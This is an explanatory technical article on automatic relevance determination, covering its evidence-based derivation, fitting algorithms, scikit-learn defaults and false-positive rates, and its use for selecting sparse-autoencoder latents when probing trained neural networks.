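# Automatic Relevance Determination and Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks

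## What are automatic relevance determination and a sparse explanation of a network?

Automatic relevance determination (ARD) is a Bayesian method for fitting models with many candidate features, only some of which help predict the outcome. Each weight, or group of weights, has a zero-centred Gaussian prior with its own variance, which is estimated from the data. When a variance shrinks to zero, its weight must also be zero, and the corresponding feature drops out of the model. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the method in the early 1990s for the inputs of small neural networks. Michael Tipping later applied it to models that are linear in their weights.

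A sparse explanation of a network accounts for one behaviour of a trained neural network using only a few of its inputs or internal parts. A large language model can have millions of candidate parts, so an automatic way to discard most of them would be useful. Automatic relevance determination (ARD) discards features as it fits a model, and its standard form has no penalty strength for the user to tune. Theory establishes much of what ARD does in simple linear regression, but there is far less evidence about what it does when applied to the insides of trained networks.

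### A linear model with too many features

Suppose an engineer has measurements of a moving system and wants to recover its equation of motion. One approach is to write down a large library of candidate terms, fit a weight to each, and hope that only the terms of the true equation survive. This is the problem behind Rudy and Sapsis (2020), in *Sparse Methods for Automatic Relevance Determination*, who work with libraries of hundreds of terms. The model is

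y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + noise,

where the x's are the candidate features and most of the true weights are zero. An ordinary least-squares fit will give almost every candidate a nonzero weight, because in a finite data set the noise correlates a little with everything.

A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, an updated distribution over the weights. In ARD, the prior for weight i is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance γᵢ, called the prior variance. A large γᵢ allows the weight to be large, and a γᵢ of zero forces it to be zero. Many papers instead use the inverse of γᵢ, called the "precision" or "regularisation constant", so a huge value of it means a tiny prior variance.

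Standard ARD chooses the variances by maximising the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood:

p(data | γ) = ∫ p(data | w) p(w | γ) dw.

The evidence is the probability of the observed data, averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. This averaging penalizes unnecessary flexibility, because widening the prior on one weight spreads a fixed total of probability over more data sets. If the weight's feature lines up well with the outcome, the wider prior makes the observed data more probable. If it lines up badly, the wider prior wastes probability in a direction where the data do not lie, and noise is the better explanation, as *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (Tipping, 2001) explains with a geometric picture. The evidence is then highest when that prior's variance is zero.

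### How ARD differs from ridge regression and the lasso

Ridge regression also corresponds to a zero-centred Gaussian prior, but with a single variance for all the weights. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, shows that when the features are uncorrelated and share one scale, ridge regression multiplies every least-squares estimate by the same factor. This makes small estimates smaller, but not zero. Rudy and Sapsis point out that the shared variance also makes the result depend on units. A length in millimetres needs a weight a thousand times smaller than the same length in metres, so one variance cannot suit both.

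The lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in that paper, limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For the same uncorrelated features, it reduces the size of every estimate by a constant, stopping at zero, so small estimates become exactly zero. In a prostate cancer data set with eight predictors, the lasso kept three. The user must choose the limit, and Tibshirani chose it for the prostate data by generalised cross-validation, which estimates prediction error from the training data.

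The lasso also has a Bayesian interpretation. Its solution is the single most probable set of weights under a double-exponential prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. ARD also drives weights to zero, although its Gaussian priors have no such peak. Tipping shows that averaging over the unknown variance of each Gaussian gives a Student-t prior on the weight. In the limiting case he uses, this prior is proportional to 1/|w|, which is even more sharply concentrated at zero than the lasso's. He advises against searching directly for the most probable weights under this prior, because the posterior typically has many separate peaks and the highest one represents it badly. In his experiments, maximising the evidence over the variances avoided this problem.

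### From network inputs to the relevance vector machine

MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge, tested ARD in a public competition that ran from December 1992 to April 1993. Entrants had to predict a building's hourly energy use from weather readings. Nobody knew how much weather history mattered, so MacKay, in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, gave small networks many versions of each reading, including moving averages over several time spans. All the weights from one input shared one regularisation constant, and each network for the first part of the contest had 28 regularisation constants in total. Ordinary weight decay, the neural-network counterpart of ridge regression, does not set the weights of irrelevant inputs to zero. MacKay claimed only that ARD would make the constants for those inputs large enough to prevent "significant overfitting", which he called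 a "soft" way of switching inputs off.

The entry won by a clear margin, but it is harder to say how much ARD contributed. When MacKay trained the finished networks further without the separate constants, their error on held-out data rose by 5% to 30%. The gap was smaller on the competition's test data, and for one series, heating water, the networks without ARD did slightly better (a root-mean-square error of 0.495 against 0.532). MacKay thought the greatest benefit may have been guidance on which inputs to include. He also warned that maximising the evidence over many constants at once can lead to a point that is unrepresentative of the whole distribution, which is a concern for anyone with thousands of features.

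Neal, at the University of Toronto, used the same kind of prior but sampled from the posterior with a Monte Carlo method. The summary of his thesis, which became the 1996 book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, describes the Bayesian approach as effective "in automatically determining the relevance of inputs". Like MacKay's claim, this concerns a network's inputs during training, and neither man was trying to explain a network that had already been trained.

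Tipping's relevance vector machine went further by giving each weight its own prior variance, and Tipping claimed that the majority of weights were "automatically set to zero during the learning process". The features in his model are kernel functions, one for each training example, and each measures how similar a new example is to that training example. He compared the model with the support vector machine, a popular method with the same functional form. On 100 noise-free points from the curve sin(x)/x, the support vector machine used 36 kernel functions and the relevance vector machine used 9, with a smaller maximum error. Across a set of regression benchmarks, the relevance vector machine used on average 15% as many kernel functions as the support vector machine.

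The drawback was that computation in Tipping's basic algorithm grows with the cube of the number of features. *Efficient Network Automatic Relevance Determination* (2025) presents three variants that reduce the computation needed by an ARD model for linear relationships.

### What there is to explain in a trained network

A researcher explains a trained network by running it on many inputs with its weights fixed, recording the activity of its parts, and looking for a few parts that account for some behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. The researcher must first choose which parts to consider, and this choice limits what any selection method can find.

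The simplest candidates for units of explanation are the inputs, such as the words of a prompt. Other candidates are the network's hidden units (neurons) and, in language models, attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Neither neurons nor heads make tidy units of explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that individual neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things.

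Researchers therefore often turn to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to reproduce the large network's activations through a wide middle layer, in which only a few units may be active at a time. These units are called latents, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single understandable feature. The reproduction is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from 16 million latents reduced its performance to that of a model with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. An explanation in terms of latents is therefore partly an explanation of an approximation to the network.

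A probe is a small model trained to predict a property or behaviour from a network's activations. If the probe is linear and the target is numerical, this is the linear regression problem described above, with latents or neurons as the features, and ARD applies without change. If the target is a yes-or-no behaviour, the average over the weights has no closed form, so Tipping's method uses an approximation.

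A good probe shows that a few activations suffice to predict a behaviour, but not that the network uses them, since activations can correlate with a behaviour without causing it. To find the parts the network uses, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that still reproduces the behaviour when everything else is removed or replaced. *Mechanist* (2026) lists two common automatic methods. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) cuts connections one after another and checks the effect of each cut, while EAP-IG (Edge Attribution Patching with Integrated Gradients) uses gradients to score the connections. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely the reduced network matches the original. A behaviour causally relies on a few parts if a small circuit is highly faithful.

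Sharkey and colleagues write that usually no small set of latents captures the concept a researcher wants, though they mention a single latent that tracked whether sentences were grammatically acceptable more accurately than the data set's official labels. The available latents also depend on the autoencoder's training data. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked good latents for refusal, while ones trained on chat data had them. ARD can select only from the features it is given, and it selects one set for all inputs, whereas an autoencoder activates a different few latents on each input.

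### Three claims in the word "sparse"

In a paper, a "sparse" solution may be one in which some weights are exactly zero, only a few weights are nonzero, or the nonzero weights belong to the features that matter. A model with 500 exact zeros among its 1,000 weights is still large, and a model with only five nonzero weights may have them on the wrong features.

Exact zeros are a matter of mathematics, and small changes in the prior can destroy them. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) gives an example from the theory of how networks learn. The model has N hidden neurons and d inputs, and the target depends on only some of the inputs. Each input j has an ARD-style inverse variance

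ρⱼ = (α₀ + N/2) / (α₀/d + (N/2)⟨wⱼ²⟩),

where ⟨wⱼ²⟩ is the average squared weight on that input and α₀ is a constant of the prior. An input with small weights gets a large ρⱼ, which shrinks its weights further, and this feedback picks out the relevant inputs. But for any positive α₀ the formula has a ceiling: ρⱼ cannot exceed d(1 + N/2α₀). The irrelevant weights become very small and stay short of zero.

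Whether ARD keeps "few" terms depends on the comparison. Rudy and Sapsis write that ARD solutions are sparse only compared with those of methods such as Bayesian ridge regression, where every coefficient is nonzero. Tipping's counts are impressively low next to those of the support vector machine, but we can't tell from them whether he found the right kernel functions, because his benchmarks have no true list to check against.

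Checking whether ARD keeps the right features requires knowing which ones are right. Tipping did this in a small test with a synthetic function that contained the term 0.1x₂. He gave the model five extra terms, and it kept x₂ with a weight of 0.102 and removed the other four. Rudy and Sapsis prove that, for uncorrelated features, ARD's weights approach the true ones as the noise shrinks, but the expected number of irrelevant terms in the model does not fall. An irrelevant term that the method keeps is a false positive, and a relevant feature that it removes is a false negative. Correlated features make the right ones harder to identify. Tipping considers two identical features and notes that the evidence fixes only the sum of their prior variances, so keeping the first, the second or both gives the same predictions. Similarly, if two latents nearly always fire together, a probe would have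 little basis for choosing between them, even if the network used only one.

### Three kinds of cutoff

How many features survive also depends on what removed the others. Three different cutoffs can do so, and papers do not always separate them.

| Cutoff | What it removes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in cutoff | Weights whose estimates are so small that the evidence is highest at a prior variance of exactly zero | The mathematics of ARD |
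| Numerical cutoff | Weights already converging to zero | A tolerance in the code |
| Selection threshold | Weights that ARD would have kept | A rule that the user adds |

Faul and Tipping justify the built-in cutoff in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*. They hold all the prior variances but one fixed and show that the evidence then has a single maximum, for which they give a formula. If the feature meets their "sparsity criterion", the maximum is exactly equivalent to deleting the weight. The cutoff is naturally measured in standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the noise in one estimated weight. For uncorrelated features with a known noise level, the cutoff is one standard error.

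The method needs a numerical cutoff because a computer approaches the maximum in steps and cannot store an infinite inverse variance. In regression, Tipping measured how well the data determine each weight on a scale from 0 to 1, and deleted the weight once this measure fell below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the precision of the machine. In classification, he deleted weights whose inverse variance had passed 10¹². Such deletions should leave the fitted model practically unchanged. A much looser tolerance might change the model, and would then be acting as a selection threshold.

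Selection thresholds change the model. Rudy and Sapsis add them to remove the extra terms that the built-in cutoff leaves in. Thresholds can also enter less visibly, through the choice of prior. Tipping's exact zeros depend on a flat prior over the logarithm of each inverse variance. He says in a footnote that the more general Gamma priors would typically leave some weights small but nonzero, so sparsity would have to come from thresholding. If a researcher fits such a version to 10,000 latents and reports the 40 with weights above 0.01, that count depends on the 0.01 threshold as well as on the data.

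## How does ARD set weights to zero, and how many irrelevant ones does it keep?

When a feature is uncorrelated with the others, ARD's built-in cutoff follows directly from the evidence formula. The same derivation shows that about a third of irrelevant features pass the cutoff, however small the noise is.

### The evidence written out

Collect the n observed outcomes in a vector y and the d candidate features in a matrix X, with one column per feature. The model is then

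y = Xw + noise,

where the noise on each outcome is Gaussian with variance σ². The priors on the weights, with variances γᵢ, are Gaussian too, so averaging over the weights leaves y with a Gaussian distribution. Its mean is zero and its covariance matrix is

C = σ²I + γ₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + γ_d x_d x_dᵀ.

The evidence is the height of this distribution at the observed y. Maximising it is the same as minimising

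L(γ) = log|C| + yᵀC⁻¹y.

The first term penalises flexibility and grows whenever any prior variance grows. The second term measures misfit and falls when C is wide in the directions where the data lie. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026), a survey of ARD in Gaussian process models, traces the flexibility penalty to averaging over the unknown function, because a fit that maximised over the function instead would have no such term and would fit the noise.

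Once ARD has chosen the variances, it estimates the weights by their posterior means, ŵ = ΓXᵀC⁻¹y, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of prior variances. Each estimated weight is therefore a multiple of its own prior variance, so a variance of zero gives a weight of exactly zero.

### The case of one uncorrelated feature

Suppose feature xᵢ is orthogonal to all the other features, meaning its product with each of them sums to zero over the data. L(γ) then splits into one part that depends only on γᵢ and another that depends only on the other variances. The least-squares estimate z = xᵢᵀy / xᵢᵀxᵢ, which has standard error s = σ/√(xᵢᵀxᵢ), contains all the information in the data about wᵢ.

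Two things can move z away from zero. The true weight has variance γ under the prior, and the noise adds a variance of s². The model therefore gives z a total variance of γ + s², and the part of L that depends on γ is

log(γ + s²) + z²/(γ + s²).

Its derivative with respect to γ is

(γ + s² − z²) / (γ + s²)².

If |z| is greater than s, the derivative is negative up to γ = z² − s² and positive beyond it, so the minimum lies at that point. If |z| is at most s, the derivative is positive for every γ above zero, and the lowest value is at the boundary, γ = 0. Both cases fit in one formula:

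best γ = the larger of 0 and z² − s².

Putting this variance into the posterior mean, zγ/(γ + s²), gives a kept weight of z(1 − s²/z²).

Under the model, the expected value of z² is γ + s². When the observed z² is smaller than s², the average from noise alone, matching it would require a negative variance γ. Variances cannot be negative, so the best γ is zero. This is how ARD's Gaussian priors can produce exact zeros even though they are smooth at zero, where the lasso's prior has a sharp spike.

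The table works out three cases and compares them with the lasso, set to have the same cutoff of one standard error.

| Estimate z | Best prior variance | Shrinkage factor | ARD weight | Lasso weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5s | 1.25s² | 0.56 | 0.83s | 0.5s |
| 5s | 24s² | 0.96 | 4.8s | 4s |

The lasso shrinks every estimate by the same amount, while ARD shrinks an estimate z by s²/z, which becomes negligible when z is large. Wipf and Nagarajan (2007), in *A New View of Automatic Relevance Determination*, identify this rule as the non-negative garrote, an estimator already used to remove noise from signals.

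ARD keeps a feature if doing so raises the evidence at all. With the best prior variance, keeping the feature whose estimate is at 5s multiplies the evidence by more than 30,000, while keeping the one at 1.5s raises it by only about 25%. ARD keeps both features, although a statistician comparing two hypotheses would give almost no weight to a ratio of 1.25.

The rule has the same form when features are correlated. Faul and Tipping hold the other variances fixed and write C₋ᵢ for the covariance matrix with feature i left out. They then compute two numbers:

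Sᵢ = xᵢᵀC₋ᵢ⁻¹xᵢ and Qᵢ = xᵢᵀC₋ᵢ⁻¹y.

They call Qᵢ a "quality" factor because it measures how much the feature helps explain the data, and Sᵢ a "sparsity" factor because it measures the penalty for widening C. The best prior variance is (Qᵢ² − Sᵢ)/Sᵢ² if Qᵢ² is greater than Sᵢ, and zero otherwise. Setting z = Qᵢ/Sᵢ and s = 1/√Sᵢ turns this back into the rule for an orthogonal feature. But when features are correlated, both z and s depend on the variances of the other features. Removing one feature can therefore push another across the cutoff, so ARD needs an iterative algorithm.

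### How the algorithms get there

Four algorithms are either in common use or the basis for ones that are. All four seek the same maximum, but only two can reach a variance of exactly zero. An orthogonal feature with z = 0.8s shows the difference. Its prior variance starts at s² and should end at zero.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the slowest method. At each step it computes the weight's posterior mean μ and posterior variance v given the current prior variance γ, then replaces γ with μ² + v. In the example, γ goes from 1 to 0.66, 0.50 and 0.40, in units of s², and is still about 0.003 after a thousand steps. It never reaches zero, because v is positive whenever γ is. Wipf and Nagarajan call EM's convergence "prohibitively slow in practice".

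MacKay's update, which Tipping also used, replaces γ with

μ² / (1 − v/γ).

The denominator measures, from 0 to 1, how well the data determine the weight. For an orthogonal feature the update reduces to γz²/(γ + s²), and the sequence in the example is 1, 0.32, 0.16, 0.09. Each later step multiplies the variance by about 0.64, so it takes about 80 steps to fall to 10⁻¹⁶. This is far faster than EM, but the variance still only approaches zero, so a numerical cutoff is needed to set it to zero. *Sparse Bayesian Methods for Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (2011) reports that updates of this type led to much faster convergence and "enhanced sparsity" in a related problem. Its program deleted coefficients once their inverse variance was very large, for example 10¹⁶.

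If a feature's prior variance is zero, both methods keep it at zero, so the feature stays out of the model even if restoring it would raise the evidence. Wipf and Nagarajan add that MacKay's update, unlike EM, can lower the evidence from one step to the next, and that neither method is guaranteed to reach even a local maximum.

The third algorithm uses Faul and Tipping's formula directly. Tipping and Faul (2003), in *Fast Marginal Likelihood Maximisation for Sparse Bayesian Models*, present it as a "highly accelerated" method that adds and deletes features one at a time:

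1. Start with a single feature in the model and every other prior variance at zero.
2. Compute Q and S for a candidate feature, whether or not it is in the model.
3. If Q² is greater than S, set its prior variance to (Q² − S)/S². This adds an absent feature or re-estimates one that is present.
4. If Q² is at most S and the feature is in the model, delete it.
5. Update the posterior, and repeat until no change raises the evidence appreciably.

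Step 4 sets the variance to an exact zero, and step 3 lets a deleted feature return. The feature with z = 0.8s would never enter the model. Faul and Tipping proved that re-estimating the variances with their formula, in any order, raises the evidence at every step until it reaches a maximum, which may be only local. Wipf and Nagarajan warn that changing one variance at a time is greedy and can be more likely to get stuck at a poor local solution when there are more features than observations.

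Their own alternative turns ARD into a series of lasso problems. The awkward part of L(γ) is log|C|, which curves downwards (it is concave) as a function of the variances. A flat surface that touches it at the current variances therefore lies above it everywhere else. Replacing log|C| with this surface gives an easier problem whose solution also lowers the true L. The steps are:

1. Give every feature a slope cᵢ, initially 1.
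2. Find the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty of 2σ²√cᵢ|wᵢ| for each feature. This is a lasso with a separate penalty strength for each weight.
3. Set each prior variance to |wᵢ|/√cᵢ.
4. Recompute the slopes as cᵢ = xᵢᵀC⁻¹xᵢ and return to step 2.

For an orthogonal feature, the slope at a prior variance of zero sets the lasso's cutoff at exactly one standard error, s. An estimate of 0.8s becomes zero in a single step. An estimate of 1.5s first shrinks to 0.5s, the ordinary lasso answer. Because this weight is positive, its prior variance increases, which reduces the slope and weakens the penalty in the next step. The weight rises to 0.68s, then 0.76s, and settles at the 0.83s in the table. Repeating these steps undoes most of the lasso's shrinkage of large weights but leaves small ones at exactly zero.

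Wipf and Nagarajan prove that this procedure converges to a local minimum of L or, rarely, a saddle point. Every intermediate solution is sparse, so a user can stop early. They also report promising preliminary results on simulated brain-imaging problems with about 100,000 features, roughly as many as a fairly large sparse autoencoder has.

### What scikit-learn deletes by default

Many researchers will encounter ARD through *ARDRegression*, a routine in the Python library scikit-learn. It uses MacKay's update and needs a numerical cutoff. By default, it keeps only features whose precision (inverse prior variance) is below 10,000, which means a prior standard deviation above 0.01. Tipping's limit for classification was 10¹², so scikit-learn's default deletes weights at a precision 100 million times lower.

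The effect of a fixed limit also depends on the features' units. Wipf and Nagarajan show that rescaling the features does not change the ARD optimum, but it does change which precisions exceed 10,000. For example, a feature measured in metres might have an estimated weight of 0.008 and a standard error of 0.0005. The estimate is 16 standard errors from zero, so the built-in cutoff would keep it almost unshrunk. But its precision would be about 15,000, so the routine would delete it on the first pass. If the same feature were measured in kilometres, its weight would be 8 and the routine would keep it. The default limit is intended as a numerical cutoff, but it acts as a selection threshold for data on a small scale.

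The opposite error is also possible. In the source code, scikit-learn gives each precision a Gamma prior with both parameters set to 10⁻⁶, which changes MacKay's update for the precision to

(1 − v/γ + 2 × 10⁻⁶) / (μ² + 2 × 10⁻⁶).

As a weight approaches zero, μ² becomes so small that the constant added to the denominator dominates. For an orthogonal feature with s = 1, z = 0.8 and a known noise level, the precision stops rising at about 425, far below 10,000. The feature therefore stays in the model with a weight of about 0.002, although the evidence alone would remove it. The loop also ends after 300 passes, or sooner if the weights change by less than 0.001 in total, so weights just inside the built-in cutoff may not reach zero.

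With the default settings, the number of nonzero coefficients can therefore be higher or lower than ARD theory predicts. Users can bring the routine closer to plain ARD by setting the Gamma parameters to zero and raising the limit.

### Why averaging over the variances leaves no exact zeros

All of these algorithms look for a single best set of prior variances. Neal instead gave the variances a distribution of their own and averaged over them by sampling. This accounts for uncertainty about relevance, but it doesn't set weights exactly to zero.

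The formula for one orthogonal feature shows why. For a given γ, the posterior mean of the weight is z multiplied by γ/(γ + s²). Maximising the evidence can select γ = 0, which makes this factor zero. Averaging instead takes the mean of the factor over all plausible values of γ. If the prior on γ is continuous, γ = 0 has zero probability and the factor is positive everywhere else, so the averaged weight is nonzero whenever z is nonzero.

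The size of the resulting weight depends on the prior chosen for γ. One simple prior makes all shrinkage factors between 0 and 1 equally likely. An estimate of 0.8s then becomes 0.34s, whereas maximising the evidence would set it to zero. An estimate of 5s becomes 4.4s. Getting a short list of features from such a fit requires a further rule, such as dropping every weight below some size.

Cai draws a similar distinction between "effective" and exact sparsity for Gaussian processes, where ARD gives each input a lengthscale. A large lengthscale means the fitted function changes slowly along that input. In an example with 120 observations and two inputs, only the first of which mattered, maximising the evidence gave lengthscales of about 1.7 and 140. The fitted function is almost flat along the second input, which is good enough for prediction, but a user who wants to call that input irrelevant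 must still choose a lengthscale threshold.

### Nearly a third of irrelevant features survive

Now take an orthogonal feature whose true weight is zero. Its estimate z consists entirely of noise, so it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. ARD keeps the feature if |z| is greater than s. A Gaussian variable lies more than one standard deviation from its mean with probability

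1 − erf(√(1/2)) ≈ 0.317,

where erf is the error function, a standard way of writing Gaussian probabilities. This is ARD's false positive rate, and Rudy and Sapsis derive it from the stopping point of the reweighted lasso. The usual 5% significance test, by comparison, has a cutoff of about two standard errors.

The proportion of irrelevant features that ARD keeps does not depend on the noise level σ. Less noise shrinks an irrelevant feature's estimated weight and its standard error by the same factor, and whether ARD keeps the feature depends only on their ratio. For the same reason, collecting more data does not reduce the proportion kept, but it does shrink the weights of the irrelevant features that remain, which improves predictions.

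Rudy and Sapsis checked the formula by simulating problems with 250 orthogonal features of varying magnitude, 25 of which had nonzero weights drawn from a standard Gaussian. They ran 50 trials, keeping the true weights fixed and drawing new noise each time. The average numbers of wrongly added and wrongly removed features agreed very well with their formulas. Plain ARD is predicted to keep about 71 of the 225 irrelevant features, so even if it found all 25 relevant ones, roughly three quarters of the features in the model would be false positives. In a version with correlated features, where ARD also had to estimate the noise level, it added 65 irrelevant features on average.

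ARD's low cutoff gives it a low rate of false negatives. In the orthogonal case, it removes a feature about 48% of the time when the true weight is one standard error, 16% when it is two, and 2% when it is three. A researcher who mainly worries about missing relevant features might accept keeping more irrelevant ones in exchange.

The figure of 31.7% assumes that the noise level is known, but in practice the algorithms estimate it from the data. Tipping estimates the noise variance by dividing the sum of squared residuals by the number of observations minus the effective number of weights that the data determine. If the estimated variance is half its true value, the cutoff falls to 0.71 true standard errors, and ARD keeps 48% of irrelevant features. Underestimation is a particular risk when there are nearly as many features as observations, because the model can then fit the noise and shrink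 the residuals.

Suppose that a probe is fitted to the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder, that 20 of them matter for some behaviour, and that the latents are orthogonal over the data. ARD would keep, on average, about 5,190 of the irrelevant latents (0.317 × 16,364), and the count would rarely differ from this by more than about 120. Even if ARD also kept all 20 relevant latents, they would make up 0.4% of the selection.

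This example is idealised, because exact orthogonality requires at least 16,384 observations and real latents are correlated to some degree. It also considers which latents survive but ignores the sizes of their estimated weights. If the 20 true latents had estimates of ten standard errors, they would rank at the top, because only about one irrelevant latent in the whole set would exceed four standard errors by chance. But the user would then be selecting latents mainly by ranking them and choosing a cutoff, rather than by ARD's exact zeros.

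### The theorem that promises maximal sparsity

These numbers seem to contradict a well-known result. *Sparse Bayesian Learning for Basis Selection* (Wipf and Rao, 2004) proved that, without noise, the evidence can reach its highest value at the sparsest set of weights that reproduces the data. *ℓ0-norm Minimization for Basis Selection* (Wipf and Rao) strengthened this by showing that only maximally sparse solutions attain the global optimum as the assumed noise variance goes to zero. The lasso has this guarantee only under restrictive conditions.

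Their setting has more features than observations, so that many different sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Let ε be the noise variance that the model assumes, and consider a perfect fit that uses k features, where k is at most n. The k features account for k of the n dimensions of the data. In the other n − k dimensions, C contains only the assumed noise. The cost is therefore

L = (n − k) log ε + a bounded remainder.

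As ε shrinks toward zero, log ε goes to minus infinity, so L is lowest for the perfect fit with the largest n − k, which is the one with the fewest features.

The proof requires noiseless data. In the orthogonal case, such data give every irrelevant feature an estimate of exactly zero. Its ratio z/s is then zero for any positive ε, and ARD removes it. If the data contain any noise, and the model assumes the right amount of it, the ratio has a standard Gaussian distribution and 31.7% of the irrelevant features pass. The false positive rate therefore drops from 31.7% to zero only when the noise disappears completely. Assuming a tiny ε for noisy data does not help, because a small set of features no longer fits the data perfectly. The misfit term grows like 1/ε, so the optimum includes extra features to fit the noise.

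A probe on a network's activations is normally an example of the noisy case because, even if the network is deterministic, any behaviour the chosen features cannot express acts as noise in the regression.

Wipf and Rao show that, even with noisy data, every local optimum of the evidence gives a solution with at most n nonzero weights, where n is the number of observations. At such an optimum, a probe with 16,384 latents and 1,000 prompts would keep at most 1,000 latents. But this limit comes from the size of the data set, so it would be the same whether 20 latents mattered or none did.

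ARD can also miss the global optimum, because the evidence can have many local optima. Wipf and Rao compared ARD with FOCUSS, an algorithm that pursues sparsity directly in the weights. They generated noiseless problems with 20 observations and 7 nonzero weights, and for each problem size collected 1,000 cases in which FOCUSS had got stuck at an inferior solution. Between 1.6% and 4.9% of these solutions were also local optima for ARD. When they started ARD from the solutions that were not, it found the sparsest solution about half the time and otherwise stopped at another local optimum. ARD did much better than FOCUSS in this experiment, but even without noise it often missed the solution that the theorem describes.

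### Overfitting through the prior variances

ARD can overfit the prior variances, because it chooses them by maximisation and has one for each feature. Averaging over the weights protects only against overfitting the weights for given variances.

Cai reports that Qi, Minka and colleagues observed in 2004 that ARD can overfit when it maximises the evidence, and that they proposed selecting features by leave-one-out predictive performance instead. This measures how well the model predicts each observation after learning only from the others. A feature that merely fits noise can raise the evidence without improving these predictions.

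In the orthogonal case, choosing the best prior variance for an irrelevant feature never lowers the log evidence, and raises it by only about 0.12 on average. Over the 16,364 irrelevant latents in the example above, the total rise is nearly 2,000, all of it from fitting noise. Comparing two feature sets by their maximised evidence would therefore favour the larger set of candidates, even if the additional ones were irrelevant. Neal's averaging over the variances avoids this problem, but it sets no weights exactly to zero.

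The irrelevant features ARD keeps harm predictions less than their number suggests, because ARD heavily shrinks estimates near the cutoff. For orthogonal features, the average squared error in an irrelevant weight is a third of what it is under least squares. A model can therefore predict noticeably better than least squares even when most of the features it keeps are irrelevant.

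## What do added penalties and thresholds change?

ARD keeps irrelevant features, which do little harm to its predictions but make the list of selected features far too long. Rudy and Sapsis compare five additions to ARD that remove more of these features. Two change the quantity ARD optimises. The other three fit ARD, delete some features by an extra rule, and repeat until the rule deletes no more.

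All five additions raise the cutoff above one standard error. If the features are orthogonal and share one scale, any setting of one addition has a matching setting of another that keeps the same features. The additions behave differently when the noise level, the amount of data or the units change.

### Five ways to raise the cutoff

As before, z is the least-squares estimate of one weight and s is its standard error, and the features are orthogonal.

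**Noise inflation** gives ARD a noise variance of ασ² instead of σ², with α greater than 1. This replaces s² with αs² in the rule for the best prior variance, so the cutoff becomes √α standard errors. As the noise vanishes, the cutoff shrinks along with s, and every truly nonzero weight eventually passes it. As in plain ARD, the false positive rate does not depend on the noise level. It is 1 − erf(√(α/2)). The cutoff is a number of standard errors, so the units of the features do not matter.

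**A penalty on the prior variances** adds λγᵢ to the cost L(γ) for each feature. The cost is then lowest at γᵢ = 0 whenever |z| is below s√(1 + λs²). As the noise falls, λs² becomes negligible and this cutoff approaches one standard error. For a fixed λ, cleaner data therefore increase the false positive rate towards the 31.7% of plain ARD. The user can prevent this by raising λ as the noise falls. The penalty also depends on the units of the weight, because λ multiplies the weight's prior variance.

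**Size thresholding** deletes every feature whose fitted weight is smaller than t. The cutoff for z is (t + √(t² + 4s²))/2, which is a little above t because ARD has already shrunk the weight. As the noise vanishes, the cutoff approaches t and the false positive rate falls to zero. Thresholding then always misses true weights smaller than t. Like scikit-learn's default limit, the threshold depends on the features' units.

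**Density thresholding** looks at the posterior of each weight, a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, and deletes the feature if the density at zero,

(2πv)^(−1/2) exp(−μ²/2v),

is above a set limit. The factor in front grows as v shrinks, so with less noise the mean must lie more standard deviations from zero to survive. With a limit of 1, for example, the cutoff is 2.9 standard errors when s is 0.01 and 4.2 when s is 0.0001. In the units of the weight, it has fallen from 0.029 to 0.00042. Both error rates therefore go to zero as the noise vanishes. The limit depends on units too, but only weakly, because the cutoff changes with the logarithm of the scale.

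**A penalty for each nonzero weight** comes from a prior that multiplies the probability by e^τ for each weight that is exactly zero. This leaves the evidence unchanged, because a single point contributes nothing to the integral, but it changes which set of weights is most probable. Finding the best set of deletions requires comparing every subset of features, so Rudy and Sapsis instead treat the weights separately and delete a feature if μ²/2v is less than τ. They note that the same test has been used to prune connections in Bayesian neural networks.

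The last rule turns out to match noise inflation. For a kept feature, plain ARD gives

μ = z(1 − s²/z²) and v = s²(1 − s²/z²),

so μ²/v = z²/s² − 1. The charge deletes the feature when this is less than 2τ, which means when z² is less than (2τ + 1)s². Noise inflation deletes it when z² is less than αs². The two rules keep the same features when α = 2τ + 1. A cutoff of four standard errors, for instance, corresponds to α = 16 or τ = 7.5.

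| Addition | False positive rate as noise vanishes | False negatives as noise vanishes | Depends on units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise inflation | Constant | None | No |
| Variance penalty, fixed λ | Rises to 31.7% | None | Yes |
| Size threshold | Falls to zero | All true weights below t | Yes |
| Density threshold | Falls to zero | None | Weakly |
| Charge per nonzero weight | Constant | None | No |

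Additions that keep the same features can still give them different weights. For an estimate of 5s with every cutoff set at 4s, the three thresholding rules leave the weight at 4.8s, the same as plain ARD. Noise inflation shrinks it to 1.8s, because the assumed noise level is now much higher than the actual one, and the variance penalty shrinks it to about 1.0s. Anyone who selects features with noise inflation or the variance penalty would benefit from refitting the selected features without that addition before interpreting their weights.

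### A test with 250 correlated features

Rudy and Sapsis tested all the methods on the correlated version of their 250-feature problem, again with 25 true weights drawn from a standard Gaussian. There were 250 observations, and the noise had a tenth of the standard deviation of the signal. The condition number, which is the ratio of the feature matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, was 100. It would be 1 for orthogonal features of equal scale. The table gives averages over 100 trials. The last column, calculated from those averages, is the share of selected features that were irrelevant.

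| Method | False terms added | Relevant terms missed | Irrelevant share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ARD | 65.38 | 2.15 | 74% |
| Noise inflation | 35.13 | 1.84 | 60% |
| Variance penalty | 60.44 | 2.00 | 72% |
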